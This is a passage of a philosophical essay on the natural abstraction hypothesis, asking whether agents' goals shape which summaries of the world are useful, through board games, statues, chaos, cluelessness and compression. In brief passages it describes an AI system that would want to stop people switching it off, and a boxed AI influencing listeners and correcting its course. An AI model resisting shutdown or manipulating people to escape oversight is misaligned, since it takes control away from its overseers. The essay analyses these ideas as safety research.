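The same commenter suggested letting A and B play on one board. They want the same colour on 18 squares (the eight middle squares in the top half and the ten rim squares in the bottom half) and opposite colours on the other 18. When A turns a square in the top half black, B will turn it white again if it is on the rim and leave it alone if it is in the middle. If A knows only that the square is in the top half, it can estimate a 10 in 18 chance that B will interfere. If it also knows whether the square is on the rim, it can predict what B will do. It can then save effort by leaving the 18 agreed squares to B.

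So A now has a use for B's groups, although A's utility function hasn't changed. A might sort the squares into contested and uncontested ones rather than rim and middle, but for a player that already knows the halves, the two sortings contain the same information.

The commenter concluded that whether these groups are natural depends on what counts as nature. If nature is only the board, none of the groups are natural, because they come from the utility functions. If it includes the players, the groups used by whoever is playing are natural, so all four are when both players are on the board. This is a good answer to the post's claim that two systems need similar utility functions to converge on similar abstractions. But it also implies that goals help determine which abstractions are natural, since a different opponent would have given A different groups to learn.

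It also depends on A having a reason to predict B, and the post's discussion of honeybees suggests that A may not have one. Bees dance to tell other bees about flowers some 40 metres away. People can learn what the dance means, but according to the post, this took years of study even by people who particularly wanted to understand bees. The commenter agreed that the dance is a natural concept for anyone trying to understand bees, though only "in a trivial way". Most people ignore bees and never need the concept.

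### Particular objects

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of goal tied to one nearby thing. He argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. One reason is that a thing can have a special relation to a particular person. Another is that people can value something as the particular thing it is, and not just for the value it contains. The bias is not absolute, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes the essay.

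Cohen gives the example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He says this person treats the old statue as a mere vessel of aesthetic value. Suppose instead that a museum secretly replaces the statue with an atom-for-atom copy and destroys all evidence of the swap. Visitors will have the same experiences as before. A curator who cares only about visitors' experiences should be indifferent to the swap, but a curator who agrees with Cohen should object. The proof about expected utility doesn't cover the second curator, because that curator's utility depends directly on which statue is in the museum.

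A more detailed summary of the statue would not help, because the original and the copy have the same detailed state but different histories. Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. The dress may be valuable because of its connection with her, even if nothing in the fabric distinguishes it from another dress.

In practice, records, photographs and people's memories usually help to identify the original statue, so which statue is the original will normally be redundant information. If someone shuffles two identical statues and keeps no record, that one bit of information is lost, and a person who cares about the original can only look after both.

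Goals of this sort count less against the idea that agents share concepts than against the claim that agents have no reason to prefer one state to another with the same f(X). Hardly anyone who loves a statue minds when it loses a little dust. Wanting to keep a particular statue requires the concept of a statue and some way of keeping track of that one, but no new way of grouping atoms.

But different people will keep track of different objects. Nebel reports Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves attachment, that attachment requires acquaintance, and that people can only be acquainted with things that exist. If he is right, these goals begin with contact between a person and a thing, and two people with the same general tastes may become attached to different statues. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) also bases the reason for preserving things on attachment.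 People become attached to the things in their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and breaking the attachment hurts. On this account, a swap that nobody discovers seems much less objectionable, because it is largely the attached person's experience that matters.

### Experiences

An experience can matter a great deal to someone without making any difference far away. Suppose a person has an itch for a minute, doesn't scratch it and then forgets it. A week later, nobody could tell whether it happened. If a summary of that minute kept only what has usable effects at a distance, it would leave out the itch, which may be all the person cared about at the time.

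Nebel argues that people don't treat sensory pleasures as they treat statues. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it if a better one could take its place. He suggests, on behalf of Scheffler's view, that people may value such sensations only as sensations of a certain type. A goal about experience would then depend on a summary of the brain's state rather than on every detail. But the summary would have to group together brain states that feel the same, and those may not be the ones that have the same effects on distant things.

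Goals about experience can also change how one groups things outside the body. Sugar, aspartame and lead acetate all taste sweet to people, though they have little in common chemically. A cat, which can't taste sweetness, would have no use for the category. A creature that cared only about the next few seconds of taste could treat the three substances alike. If it also cared about the following year, it would have to distinguish lead acetate from the other two because lead acetate is poisonous, a difference that matters to many other agents too.

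### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

What counts as "sweet" depends on the body of whoever uses the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that some of the most important concepts in AI safety depend on the mind in a similar way, in a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). In the post, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and put the chance that this view is right at perhaps 10–20%. He thought the stakes were high because an AI system can't reliably follow instructions that use human concepts if those concepts can't be translated into its own.

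Yudkowsky answered that he expects an AI system's concepts to resemble human ones to some extent when they are used purely to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if it had the concept of an electron. He expects less resemblance in concepts about actions, and much less in reflective concepts, which partly involve facts about the system's own internals. One example he gives of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI system may have nothing like human effort, so it may sort problems by which of seven categories of methods work on them. He allowed that it might still have some counterpart to the human concept.

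Yudkowsky said that human values and corrigibility are both "heavily reflective". An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Another participant in the discussion said human values are reflective because people care about their own emotions and want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot only wants less blue stuff in the universe, its goal refers to the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

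A reflective concept can be written as a function c(X, M), where X is the thing being classified and M is the mind classifying it. Two minds can know everything about X and still classify it differently because M differs. This goes beyond the objection that summaries depend on goals, because two minds with the same goal, such as writing something easy to understand, could write very different texts.

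A mind can still learn about another mind's M. One commenter argued that he could learn what an alien species finds easy, or what it values, as facts about that species, without introspection. Another argued that an AI system would need some representation of human values to predict anything that people strongly influence. Similarly, A learns about the rim in order to predict B. What people find easy affects which textbooks sell and which software they use, so it leaves traces in many places.

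Wentworth replied about a year and a half after the original exchange. He agreed that an AI system wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for predicting people, though he wasn't confident. He also suggested that corrigibility might not be reflective. Yudkowsky had described it as how an AI system that knows it is prone to error would want another system it is building to behave. That description is reflective, but Wentworth thought it might be possible to describe the desired behaviour directly.

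However, a system that learns human values in order to predict people needs an accurate concept of those values only where they affect something it predicts. The concept could be badly wrong about feelings that people rarely act on or mention. This problem is probably worse for some concepts than for others. One commenter on Wentworth's work thought "tree" much more likely to be a natural abstraction than "justice", because human ideas of justice also depend on social instincts with a long and complicated evolutionary history.

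### Agents that steer distant things

In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) offers an answer to the problem of local goals by defining agents. A common way to model an agent is to draw a boundary around it and count every outward influence across that boundary as an action. Air molecules bumping into someone's hair would then count as actions. The boundary is also hard to place, since a driver often identifies with the whole car. And drawing a boundary around a rock would make the rock an agent too.

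Wentworth's solution is to consider only agents that optimise things many layers away from themselves. He redefines actions as the transmitted summary of what leaves the agent, and observations as the transmitted summary of what comes in. The bumping molecules can then be ignored, apart from a few summary variables such as temperature. It also matters less whether the boundary is the driver's skin or the body of the car, because information that survives over a long distance has to pass through both.

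A reader suggested testing whether something is an optimiser by looking at how its presence changes its surroundings. A messy room often becomes cleaner with a person in it, and a bowl of sweets soon empties with a child in front of it, but a rock in the corner changes very little. Wentworth agreed with the intuition. Another reader objected that the target is internal, because the child doesn't care whether there are sweets in the bowl.

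When a commenter mentioned bacteria, which follow trails of chemicals right next to them, Wentworth replied that things like humans and bacteria mostly optimise their own future states, which are distant from their present decisions. Similarly, a system trained by reinforcement learning (in which rewards shape its behaviour) acts now for a reward it will receive later, and its action usually takes effect through many intermediate steps in the environment.

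How far ahead the value of future rewards lies depends on how steeply the system discounts them. If rewards arrive at a steady rate and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, where γ is less than 1, the share of the total value that lies at least n steps ahead is γⁿ. For γ = 0.99, 90% of the value lies at least ten steps ahead and 37% at least a hundred. For γ = 0.5, only 0.1% lies at least ten steps ahead.

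Even a short delay can erase some details. A bacterium such as *E. coli* compares concentrations over a few seconds, and in that time each water molecule around it collides with others trillions of times. The bacterium therefore has no use for the molecules' exact positions, but it can use the concentration of food, which changes much more slowly. In a case like this, Wentworth's answer works without any special definition of an agent.

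The reply doesn't work for every local goal. Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about things close to it, and suggested that it would almost always need to control distant things as a means. Wentworth didn't rely on this suggestion. He wrote that if an agent doesn't care about distant things even as a means, "I probably just don't care about that agent", since it will stay in its corner of the universe and mostly not affect him.

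Soto's answer seems better. A machine that wants only a high number in its own memory will still need electricity and spare parts, and may want to stop people from switching it off. It has reason to use the same summaries as other agents for all of these, whatever it thinks about its memory. Wentworth's answer excludes such an agent only if it also doesn't rely on anything far away to achieve its goal. That exclusion is narrow, but the answer leaves the local part of the agent's goal unexplained.

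Setting aside purely local agents is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which AI systems could affect them, but less so for someone who wants an AI system to look after people. A patient who can't move or speak may have almost no influence on distant things, but a nurse should still care whether the patient is in pain. The pain is a distant Y for the nurse, and the reply helps identify which features of the medicine matter, but not which states of the patient's brain count as pain.

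Wentworth presents distance as a necessary but not sufficient condition for being an agent. A reader imagined someone who presses buttons according to the state of a rock, which would give the rock an influence on distant things. Wentworth answered that an optimiser must also keep steering towards its target when the environment changes, and that the post doesn't deal with this condition. Adam Shimi thought that telling a person from a rock is easy, and that the post assumed away the harder problem of recognising a system that pursues distant goals incompetently, which may not look like an agent at all.

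### How much of ordinary human concern is local

A person takes about a tenth of a second to notice anything, but a gas molecule's exact path becomes unpredictable in less than a billionth of a second. So even someone who cares only about themselves has no practical use for the exact motions of the molecules in a room, and in that respect almost nothing people care about is local.

Objects on a human scale are different, because many of their details last for years without affecting anything far away. Suppose two flatmates share a shelf of 36 books, and one wants them arranged by colour and the other by author. The books stay where they are put, and nobody in the next street could tell which arrangement was on the shelf. The reply gives neither flatmate a reason to adopt the other's arrangement. This case is much like the pixel game, and so are many ordinary concerns about gardens, kitchens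 and clothes.

The flatmates will still understand each other easily, because colour and authorship are useful concepts in many other places. People's local goals often combine familiar concepts in this way, but the argument about distance doesn't require them to. Someone could want the books in an order chosen by drawing lots. That order would take about 138 bits to specify, and the shelf preserves all of those bits, so the goal would be no simpler after a year.

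## Small details that have large distant effects

If one of the flatmates spends ten seconds looking for a book and misses her train, the order of the books on the shelf may affect whom she meets that day, whom she marries and which children she has. Many other small details have large distant effects, which seems to be a problem for the claim that distant things depend on a system X only through a small summary f(X).

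Small details with large distant effects are more or less of a problem for the reply depending on whether anyone can use those effects, either by working out the detail from the outcome or by setting the detail to bring about a chosen outcome.

### Effects that nobody can aim

Suppose a butterfly can decide whether a storm hits a certain port next month, but so can countless other wingbeats and gusts. Let B be 1 if the butterfly flaps its wings and 0 if it doesn't. Let N be 0 or 1 depending on everything else, and suppose the storm hits whenever B and N differ. If N is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then

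P[storm | do(B = 1)] = P[storm | do(B = 0)] = 1/2

For any value of N, the storm would have gone the other way if the butterfly had behaved differently. But someone who wants to save the port has no reason to prefer a flap to no flap, so f(X) can leave the butterfly out. The proof about expected utility uses only the probabilities of the storm's path with and without a flap, so it covers effects of this kind too.

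Knowing most of N hardly helps. A forecaster who gets each of a thousand yes-or-no facts right 99% of the time has almost no idea whether an odd number of them are true. A reader of Wentworth's posts imagined an even more extreme case, a device that displays the exact number of photons in its past light cone (the region from which light could have reached it). The number depends on the inner workings of many kinds of things, but people could treat it as random and still predict the rest of the world as well as before.

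Sensitivity to small details doesn't alone prevent aiming at a distant outcome, though. Near the point where the pulls of the earth and the sun balance, small pushes have large effects on a spacecraft's later path. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used this sensitivity and several close passes of the moon to send the probe ISEE-3 to a comet with little fuel. This worked because only a few bodies had much effect on the probe's path, which the engineers could measure and correct along the way.

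Some growing errors are also harmless. Another reader gave the example of someone who counts 1,000 cells with a 1% error. If the cells double every hour, the error after ten hours is about ten times the original population, but it is still only 1% of the new population, so the first count remains just as useful.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to stories about very powerful AI systems. In one story, a system in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, and this starts a chain of events that no human could follow. AI Impacts argues that chaos prevents any intelligence, however great, from reliably predicting some things, apparently including some facts about human brains. The changed tone of voice might well have enormous effects, but the system couldn't choose which ones. This is less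 reassuring if the system can keep talking to people, because it could then correct its course as the NASA engineers did.

### Effects that something copies

A change to a single letter of DNA lets many adults of European descent digest milk. It probably began in one person several thousand years ago, and millions of people now carry it.

By a standard approximation in genetics, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more children on average has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, and otherwise dies out. Putting such a mutation into one embryo would therefore change the probability of a large-scale fact about the distant future by about two percentage points, whereas the butterfly's wings don't change the probability of the storm.

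One of Wentworth's readers thought that genes didn't fit his picture of chaos well, because cells copy them digitally and noise doesn't wipe out their effects. The reader added that people also resist chaos, for example by locking up things they want to keep. Another reader answered that a gene is a good abstraction, since a summary can describe one small part of a system. This answer seems right. A mutation starts out as a detail of one molecule, but if it spreads, it becomes redundant information that anyone can read from any carrier.

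Machines can give a single particle large distant effects. Suppose someone decides to take a job in Lima if a Geiger counter clicks within the next minute. A particle from a decaying nucleus knocks electrons off gas atoms in the counter's tube, these electrons knock off more, and the resulting pulse of many millions of electrons makes a click. By evening, the new employer and an airline have records that depend on whether one nucleus decayed. Soto imagined a similar case in which an electron's position determines whether a person survives, and noted that an agent would then have reason to start tracking that electron.

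A password works in much the same way. One wrong character keeps a customer out of a bank account, but how hard the customer presses each key makes no difference, because the bank built its system to check only the characters.

These details are consistent with the equation, because the summary f* includes any detail that changes the probabilities for Y, however physically small. But they show that one can't tell from a system alone which of its details matter far away. If the same nucleus were in a lump of rock, a summary of the rock would omit it. A physicist who knew everything about the nucleus but nothing about its surroundings couldn't say whether f(X) should include its decay.

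### The last tree

Wentworth's example of the last tree on a destroyed earth also depends on the surroundings, because the tree's DNA sequence would help predict similar trees if any were left.

He later described the typical genome of a tree species as a natural latent. Given that genome and some general background knowledge, the trees are roughly independent, and a moderate sample of them is enough to estimate the genome. Long before biologists could sequence DNA, they could infer that something like it existed, because something had to make the trees similar enough to interbreed. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* makes the same point about pencils. Someone can learn from many different pencils that they usually consist of wood around a graphite core, and can then use this to predict what many others are made of.

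The last tree's genome is still redundant within the tree, because living cells in the leaves and roots contain copies of it. The genome would be a good summary for someone trying to learn about the roots from a leaf.

Suppose the last tree can pollinate itself and its seeds find soil, so that a new forest grows from it. A mutation that makes no difference to survival eventually spreads to the whole population with a probability equal to its initial share of the gene copies. Each tree has two copies of the gene, so a mutation in one of the last tree's copies has a 1 in 2 chance of spreading to every tree in the new forest. In a forest of a million trees, a mutation in one copy in one tree has a 1 in 2 million chance. So although the typical genome is more useful for predicting other trees when there are many of them, an individual tree's peculiarities have more influence on the future when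 it is the only one left.

### Channels that agents build

In these examples, it is already settled which details get copied. But agents can also build new ways to detect and preserve details, which is a stronger objection to the reply. A thermal camera shows people differences in heat they can't see, a microscope reveals the cells in a piece of wood, and an archive preserves the wording of a letter long after the ink would have faded.

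What people want partly determines which of these things they build. Families who care about their ancestors keep records of births, and brewers keep particular strains of yeast alive. If one flatmate posted a photograph of the bookshelf every morning, people in Lima could know the order of the books.

Let c stand for the instruments, archives and other channels that exist. The probability of a distant outcome is then

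P[Y | do(X = x), c]

For any fixed c, goals don't affect what the channels transmit. The argument about expected utility works as before, and agents with different goals about Y can use the same f*. But if the agents can also choose c, their goals may affect which channels exist, and therefore which details of X reach Y.

Wentworth has a partial answer, which he gave when Soto asked about AI systems with strange goals. He compared some goals to a board game whose players find out late in the game what counts as winning. Until then, they benefit from gathering resources and information and building general-purpose tools, whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Agents with goals like this have reason to build instruments that reveal many kinds of detail.

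The history of instruments offers some support. Historians think that Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in seventeenth-century Delft, first used lenses to check the quality of cloth. He later discovered bacteria with his microscopes, although nobody had wanted a device for finding them.

Soto restated Wentworth's argument in terms of the distinctions an agent can draw. In his version, agents begin with different senses and goals, but as they build more general tools they can draw more distinctions, and they end up able to draw similar ones. He found this reasonable, though he expected some dependence on each agent's history to remain and wanted more quantitative arguments. The argument is also weaker for an agent that knows from the start exactly what it wants, such as the owner of the probe with the coin-toss pattern.

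Channels take resources to build, which limits how many there can be. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody will ever track more than a minute fraction of them. Building channels therefore adds only a little to the transmitted summary compared with what it leaves out. But one agent may want exactly that added information while another has no use for it.

Sometimes closer attention is enough, without a new instrument. One commenter on the Soto–Wentworth exchange gave the example of the whitebark pine, which sprawls like a shrub on exposed mountainsides and grows upright in milder places. Someone who looks only at shape would group the sprawling trees with other shrubs, but anyone who looks at more features needs the concept of the species to explain what the sprawling and upright trees have in common.

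People also have concepts for things that no existing channel reveals. Another commenter gave the example of an old document about an ancient event for which little evidence survives. Anyone can count the document's letters, but even a very good historian may be unable to make the future differ predictably depending on whether it is accurate, and yet people readily talk about its accuracy. Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems doesn't account for all human concepts. He still expects "accurate" to summarise information that is relevant far away, but in a more complicated model that includes people's beliefs and how they correspond to the world. One could add that the accuracy of most documents does make a detectable difference, and that an archaeologist might yet find new evidence about this one.

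### Concepts that become natural because people use them

In the 2021 comments on Wentworth's project, a reader observed that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because others then need the concept to predict things far away. Wentworth answered "Yes!" and gave the example of the tree to show that this can also happen without agents.

Property law provides an example involving agents. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, it became unclear whether owners could forbid flights over their fields, and the law eventually changed so that they couldn't. Even someone with no interest in property would have to know whether owners could enforce their claims to predict where planes fly, although no instrument can detect the upper limit of a field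 in the air.

A commenter on the Soto–Wentworth exchange borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a bad abstraction, the point in America with half of the population on each side of it. This point explains very little, but the US Census Bureau publishes it after each census, so it now has some effects, at least on maps and in newspapers. These effects are small because hardly anybody bases decisions on the point.

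Wentworth's agreement with the commenter makes the reply narrower than it first appears. Two newcomers to earth with different goals would both learn that people treat land as property, and both would need that concept to predict what people do. But if earth had different inhabitants, the newcomers might have had to learn a different concept, as with the two players on one pixel board. So the natural abstractions of a world can depend heavily on the goals of its powerful inhabitants, even if they depend very little on the goals of an observer.

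### Do remote effects fade?

For more than a century, moral philosophers have discussed a version of the premise that details wash out. It matters especially for consequentialism, which in its simplest form holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. Someone who compares acts by their foreseeable consequences seems to assume that the unforeseeable ones won't reverse the result. G. E. Moore tentatively suggested in 1903 that an act's effects eventually become too slight to matter, and in 1973 J. J. C. Smart compared remote effects to "the furthermost ripples on a pond".

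Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why this is implausible. Suppose someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both are then in slightly different places for the rest of the day, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' difference will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child will do different things for a whole lifetime and have different descendants, so the number of people whose identity depends on the original act grows with each generation.

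James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism on such effects in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his story, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany, a century before the birth of Jesus, and spares a pregnant woman named Angie, an ancestor of Hitler. Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* that Angie is not very unusual. Hitler has about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, lines of ancestry going back that far, vastly more than the number of people then alive. So most people of that time with any descendants in the twentieth century could count Hitler among them.

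MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. The foreseeable consequences of many acts are "a drop in the ocean" of their actual consequences. If rightness depended on actual consequences, it would be nearly impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in initiating the Holocaust. But we can know this, so consequentialism must be false.

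Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad remote effects of an act are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has n independent remote effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of their total grows in proportion to √n. With a million such effects, the average size of the total is about 800 units. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, the chance that the act makes the world better overall is only about 50.04%.

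But the expected total is still zero, so the expected value of helping is still one unit. Greaves argues that for each story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, and that people should consider the two equally likely. In the butterfly example, this is the assumption that N is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

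Lenman objected that this relies on a principle of indifference, the principle that people should assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle leads to contradictions if applied everywhere. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which gives red a probability of 1/2, or into ten colours, which gives it 1/10. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be true, since medical statistics relies on similar assumptions, and that the matching stories about the old lady are a clear case where it applies. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's article, defends the weaker claim that nobody has to revise an estimate of one life saved because of a possible future Hitler until someone gives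 them a reason to think the risk is greater if they act.

So the ripples on the pond are a reasonable model of expected value in cases like these, though a bad model of what actually happens. The reply to the goal-relativity objection depends only on the claim about expected value.

Shiller argues for a stronger conclusion, that an act's effect on objective probabilities also fades if the world contains enough genuine chance. He measures this effect by its "probability shift", which equals total variation distance. One of his examples, a series of tosses with two oppositely biased coins, works like the noisy bit with a 2% chance of error at each step. After 100 tosses, the chance that the last one matches the bias of the first coin is slightly under 51%.

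In his main argument, Shiller treats the futures that an act leaves open as if they were a random sample of all the futures possible beforehand. Very large random samples from the same population look alike. One shuffled deck has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders, while he estimates that there are only about 10³¹ possible totals of human welfare, so even if only the shuffle varied, there could be about 10³⁶ futures for each total. If Richard had killed Angie, Hitler would not have existed, but Shiller thinks someone just like him might have been about as likely to exist.

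This argument depends mostly on the sampling assumption, which fails wherever something copies the detail. A mutation or a written law doesn't have a fixed chance of reversal every year. Shiller restricts his claim to routine acts and accepts that some acts have effects that last indefinitely.

### When the effects don't cancel

Greaves thinks a different sort of case, which she calls complex cluelessness, is much harder. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children's lives a donation for malaria nets will save. But saving children also affects the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments on the two sides don't mirror each other as the stories about the old lady do, so nobody can assume they cancel out.

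This is a problem for donors, but not really for the reply. Population size is a large-scale quantity, and any reasonable summary would include it. The difficulty is working out its consequences and their value. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, people may not be entitled to give N a probability of exactly 1/2.

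One way to model such doubts is to give a person a set of probability functions instead of one. On some of these, a flap might make the storm slightly more likely, and on others slightly less likely. Two states with the same f(X) would then no longer have exactly the same expected utility, so the proof wouldn't establish indifference. But the person would still have no overall reason to prefer a flap, so they would have no use for a summary that included the flap.

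In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Joanna Burch-Brown defends consequentialism with the statistical argument that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if the consequences of a single act are unpredictable. A pattern such as "help people who are in difficulty" is a coarse summary of many acts, and leaves out details such as the exact second at which somebody steps off the kerb.

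*Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) argues that judging acts by their actual consequences faces a problem worse than cluelessness, which Hájek calls clumsiness. It also considers whether probabilities could rescue the view. Limits on control matter to the reply. Even if an oracle told people the best moment to cross the road, to a thousandth of a second, nobody could time their steps that precisely.

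### Goals about particular future people

Suppose someone wants a particular person to be born three generations from now. Shiller treats both a person's parents and their DNA as essential to who they are, and notes that any couple can produce about 70 trillion combinations of chromosomes. If the great-grandparents are eight people alive today, each of seven conceptions must produce the right child: four in the first generation, two in the second and one in the third. Even if everybody pairs off as required, the chance that all seven do so is about 1 in 10⁹⁷.

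Almost anything people do today affects who will be alive then, so this goal is extremely sensitive to small details. Yet it gives hardly any reason to prefer one detail to another. Even if everyone paired off correctly, somebody who valued this one birth as much as 10⁹⁰ ordinary lives would have an expected benefit worth only a ten-millionth of a life. They would do best to act much like anyone who wants there to be people at all, for example by preventing wars and epidemics that might end the family lines.

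Wanting a particular person *not* to be born is similar, since nearly every possible person is already almost certain never to exist. A traveller to Angie's time could prevent Hitler's birth by delaying one of his ancestors for a few seconds. But they would have to make a political change that lasted two thousand years to make a dictator like him less likely.

Goals about future people in general are easier to pursue. Someone who stores radioactive waste safely protects whoever lives nearby in 200 years, without knowing who they will be.

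A goal about one particular future person becomes practical when someone preserves the relevant details. In 2025, an American couple had a son from an embryo that had been frozen for more than thirty years. His DNA survived because someone had wanted to keep the embryo.

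## What goals can still change among transmitted summaries

Suppose nature, instruments and archives have already determined which details of a system X reach distant places, and let f(X) be the summary they transmit. An agent with a distant goal has no reason to care about anything else in X, but it may have no use for most of f(X) either.

An agent choosing among actions needs to know only which action a has the highest expected value, E[u(Y, a) | f(X)]. Someone deciding whether to stop a machine therefore needs only a yes or no, however much information f(X) contains. An agent with a different goal will get different expected values from the same f(X), and may need the answer to a different question.

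### Parts and mixtures

The gear in Wentworth's gearbox transmits at least two quantities, its rotation speed ω and its temperature T. An observer can work out either from any small patch of the metal, and both affect things across the room. A miller who wants flour by noon may care only about the speed, while someone who wants to warm their hands may care only about the temperature, so their goals would depend on different parts of f(X).

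A goal can also depend on a combination of summaries. Suppose that running the mill costs its owner £1 a day for each revolution per second (ω) and £2 a day for each degree (T). The owner then needs to know only ω + 2T. A gear that turns 20 times a second at 40 °C costs £100 a day, and so does one that turns 10 times a second at 45 °C, so the owner has no reason to tell them apart. If lubricant becomes more expensive and each degree now costs £3, the faster, cooler gear costs £140 and the slower, hotter one £145. The owner now needs ω + 3T, although the gear and the noise around it have not changed. Since prices can vary continuously, there is a continuous range of such combinations, each sufficient for some goal.

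Wind chill, which weather forecasts often include, is a mixture of this kind. It combines air temperature and wind speed into a measure of how cold bare skin feels, so −10 °C with a wind of 30 km/h counts as about −20 °C. The formula depends on how quickly a human face loses heat, so an animal with thick fur would need a different one.

*Natural Abstraction* argues that, for any way of sorting states into groups, one can construct a goal that rewards the agent for naming the right group. That sorting is then the best one into that many groups or fewer. If f(X) has ten values, there are 511 ways to sort them into two groups. If the distant outcome reveals the value of f(X), each of the 511 is the best one-bit summary for some distant goal. So the objection that good summaries depend on goals applies in full within f(X), much as it did to the squares in the pixel game.

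One defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis argues that goals only affect which systems people choose to model, and that the abstractions are in the systems themselves. For example, a long list of particle positions might turn out to describe two stars orbiting each other, which is a mathematical fact about the particles regardless of what anybody wants. This is a good reason to think that f(X) doesn't depend on goals, but it doesn't explain why an agent should divide f(X) into speed and temperature rather than into two mixtures of them.

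### Whether natural abstractions are discrete

Wentworth answers that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, meaning that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. If he is right, goals can select natural abstractions from a list but can't blend them. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the claim with the gear. The gear's speed ω and temperature T are natural abstractions, but aω + bT with arbitrary a and b is not, even though every patch of the gear contains enough information to calculate it. Redundancy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for being a natural abstraction.

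Wentworth uses snow as an example. People on a tropical island may never form the concept because they have no use for it. But he doesn't expect two people who do have the concept to hold versions of it that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Skiers may distinguish several kinds of snow, and he considers each kind a separate, unambiguous concept.

His main evidence is that people can learn what a word means from a few examples. Suppose things have 20 yes-or-no features, which gives about a million possible combinations. If a word could apply to any set of these combinations, it would have 2 to the power of a million possible meanings. Each example rules out at best half of the remaining meanings, so learning the word would take at least about a million examples. If there are only a thousand plausible meanings, ten well-chosen examples can be enough.

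This is good evidence that people consider only a tiny fraction of the possible meanings, but it doesn't show that the plausible ones are discrete. Suppose "tall" means taller than some borderline between 1 and 2 metres. The possible borderlines form a continuum, yet ten well-chosen examples would locate the right one to within a millimetre. People might also consider the same few meanings because they have similar brains, rather than because of how the world is structured.

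As *Natural Abstractions* points out, none of Wentworth's theorems shows that abstractions are discrete. The mathematics produces all the redundant information at once and doesn't show how it divides into separate concepts. The survey also allows that slightly different versions of a concept may suit agents with different values, but Wentworth thinks this ambiguity is too small for neighbouring concepts to merge. Charlie Steiner has speculated that there may be too many similar natural abstractions for them to help much with AI alignment.

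In *The Plan*, his yearly research update, John Wentworth (2025) reports some progress on this problem. He says the conditions for natural latents can "to some extent" determine how a summary divides into components. For example, one can divide a summary of an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors by looking for components that are natural latents over different physical parts of the circuit.

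The same idea seems to work for the gear. Its teeth turn the next gear, which may sit in a cooler part of the machine. The casing picks up the gear's heat but doesn't turn. Someone who sees only the next gear can work out the speed, and someone who touches only the casing can estimate the temperature, but neither can calculate ω + 2T. Comparing what different parts of the machine have in common therefore separates speed from temperature without referring to anyone's goals.

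A ship's position as a whole may well be a natural abstraction, but it does not divide into discrete parts. Every observer who can locate the ship learns how far north and how far east it is, and these coordinates are no more natural than distances to the north-east and south-east. A captain worried about running aground on a straight coast needs only the ship's distance from that coast. Since coasts can run in any direction, the possible one-number summaries form a continuum, and which one the captain needs depends on the captain's goal.

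### When memory is short

One reader of Wentworth's 2021 project post asked what happens when even the transmitted summary is too large for an agent to think about. The reader compared this to data compression. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, preserves everything, so the best method doesn't depend on what the user cares about. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, has to discard some information. JPEG files usually store colour less precisely than brightness because people hardly notice the difference, but this would be a poor choice for someone using photographs to measure colour.

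A small calculation shows how much goals can matter. Suppose f(X) consists of two independent quantities, A and B, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. An agent has four bits of memory to divide between them. With r bits for one quantity, the smallest possible average squared error is 2⁻²ʳ, so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter. (This is a theoretical limit, which one approaches by compressing many cases together.) If the agent cares 16 times as much about errors in A as about errors in B, and uses a bits for A, its loss is

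16 × 2⁻²ᵃ + 2⁻²⁽⁴⁻ᵃ⁾

The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at a = 3. For an agent with the opposite priorities, the best split is the reverse:

| Bits for A and B | Loss if A matters 16 times as much | Loss if B matters 16 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1.06 | 16.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 4.02 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.02 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | 16.00 | 1.06 |

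An agent that has to use the other agent's memory loses eight times as much as it needs to. Both quantities reach distant places equally well, so distance gives no reason to prefer either split.

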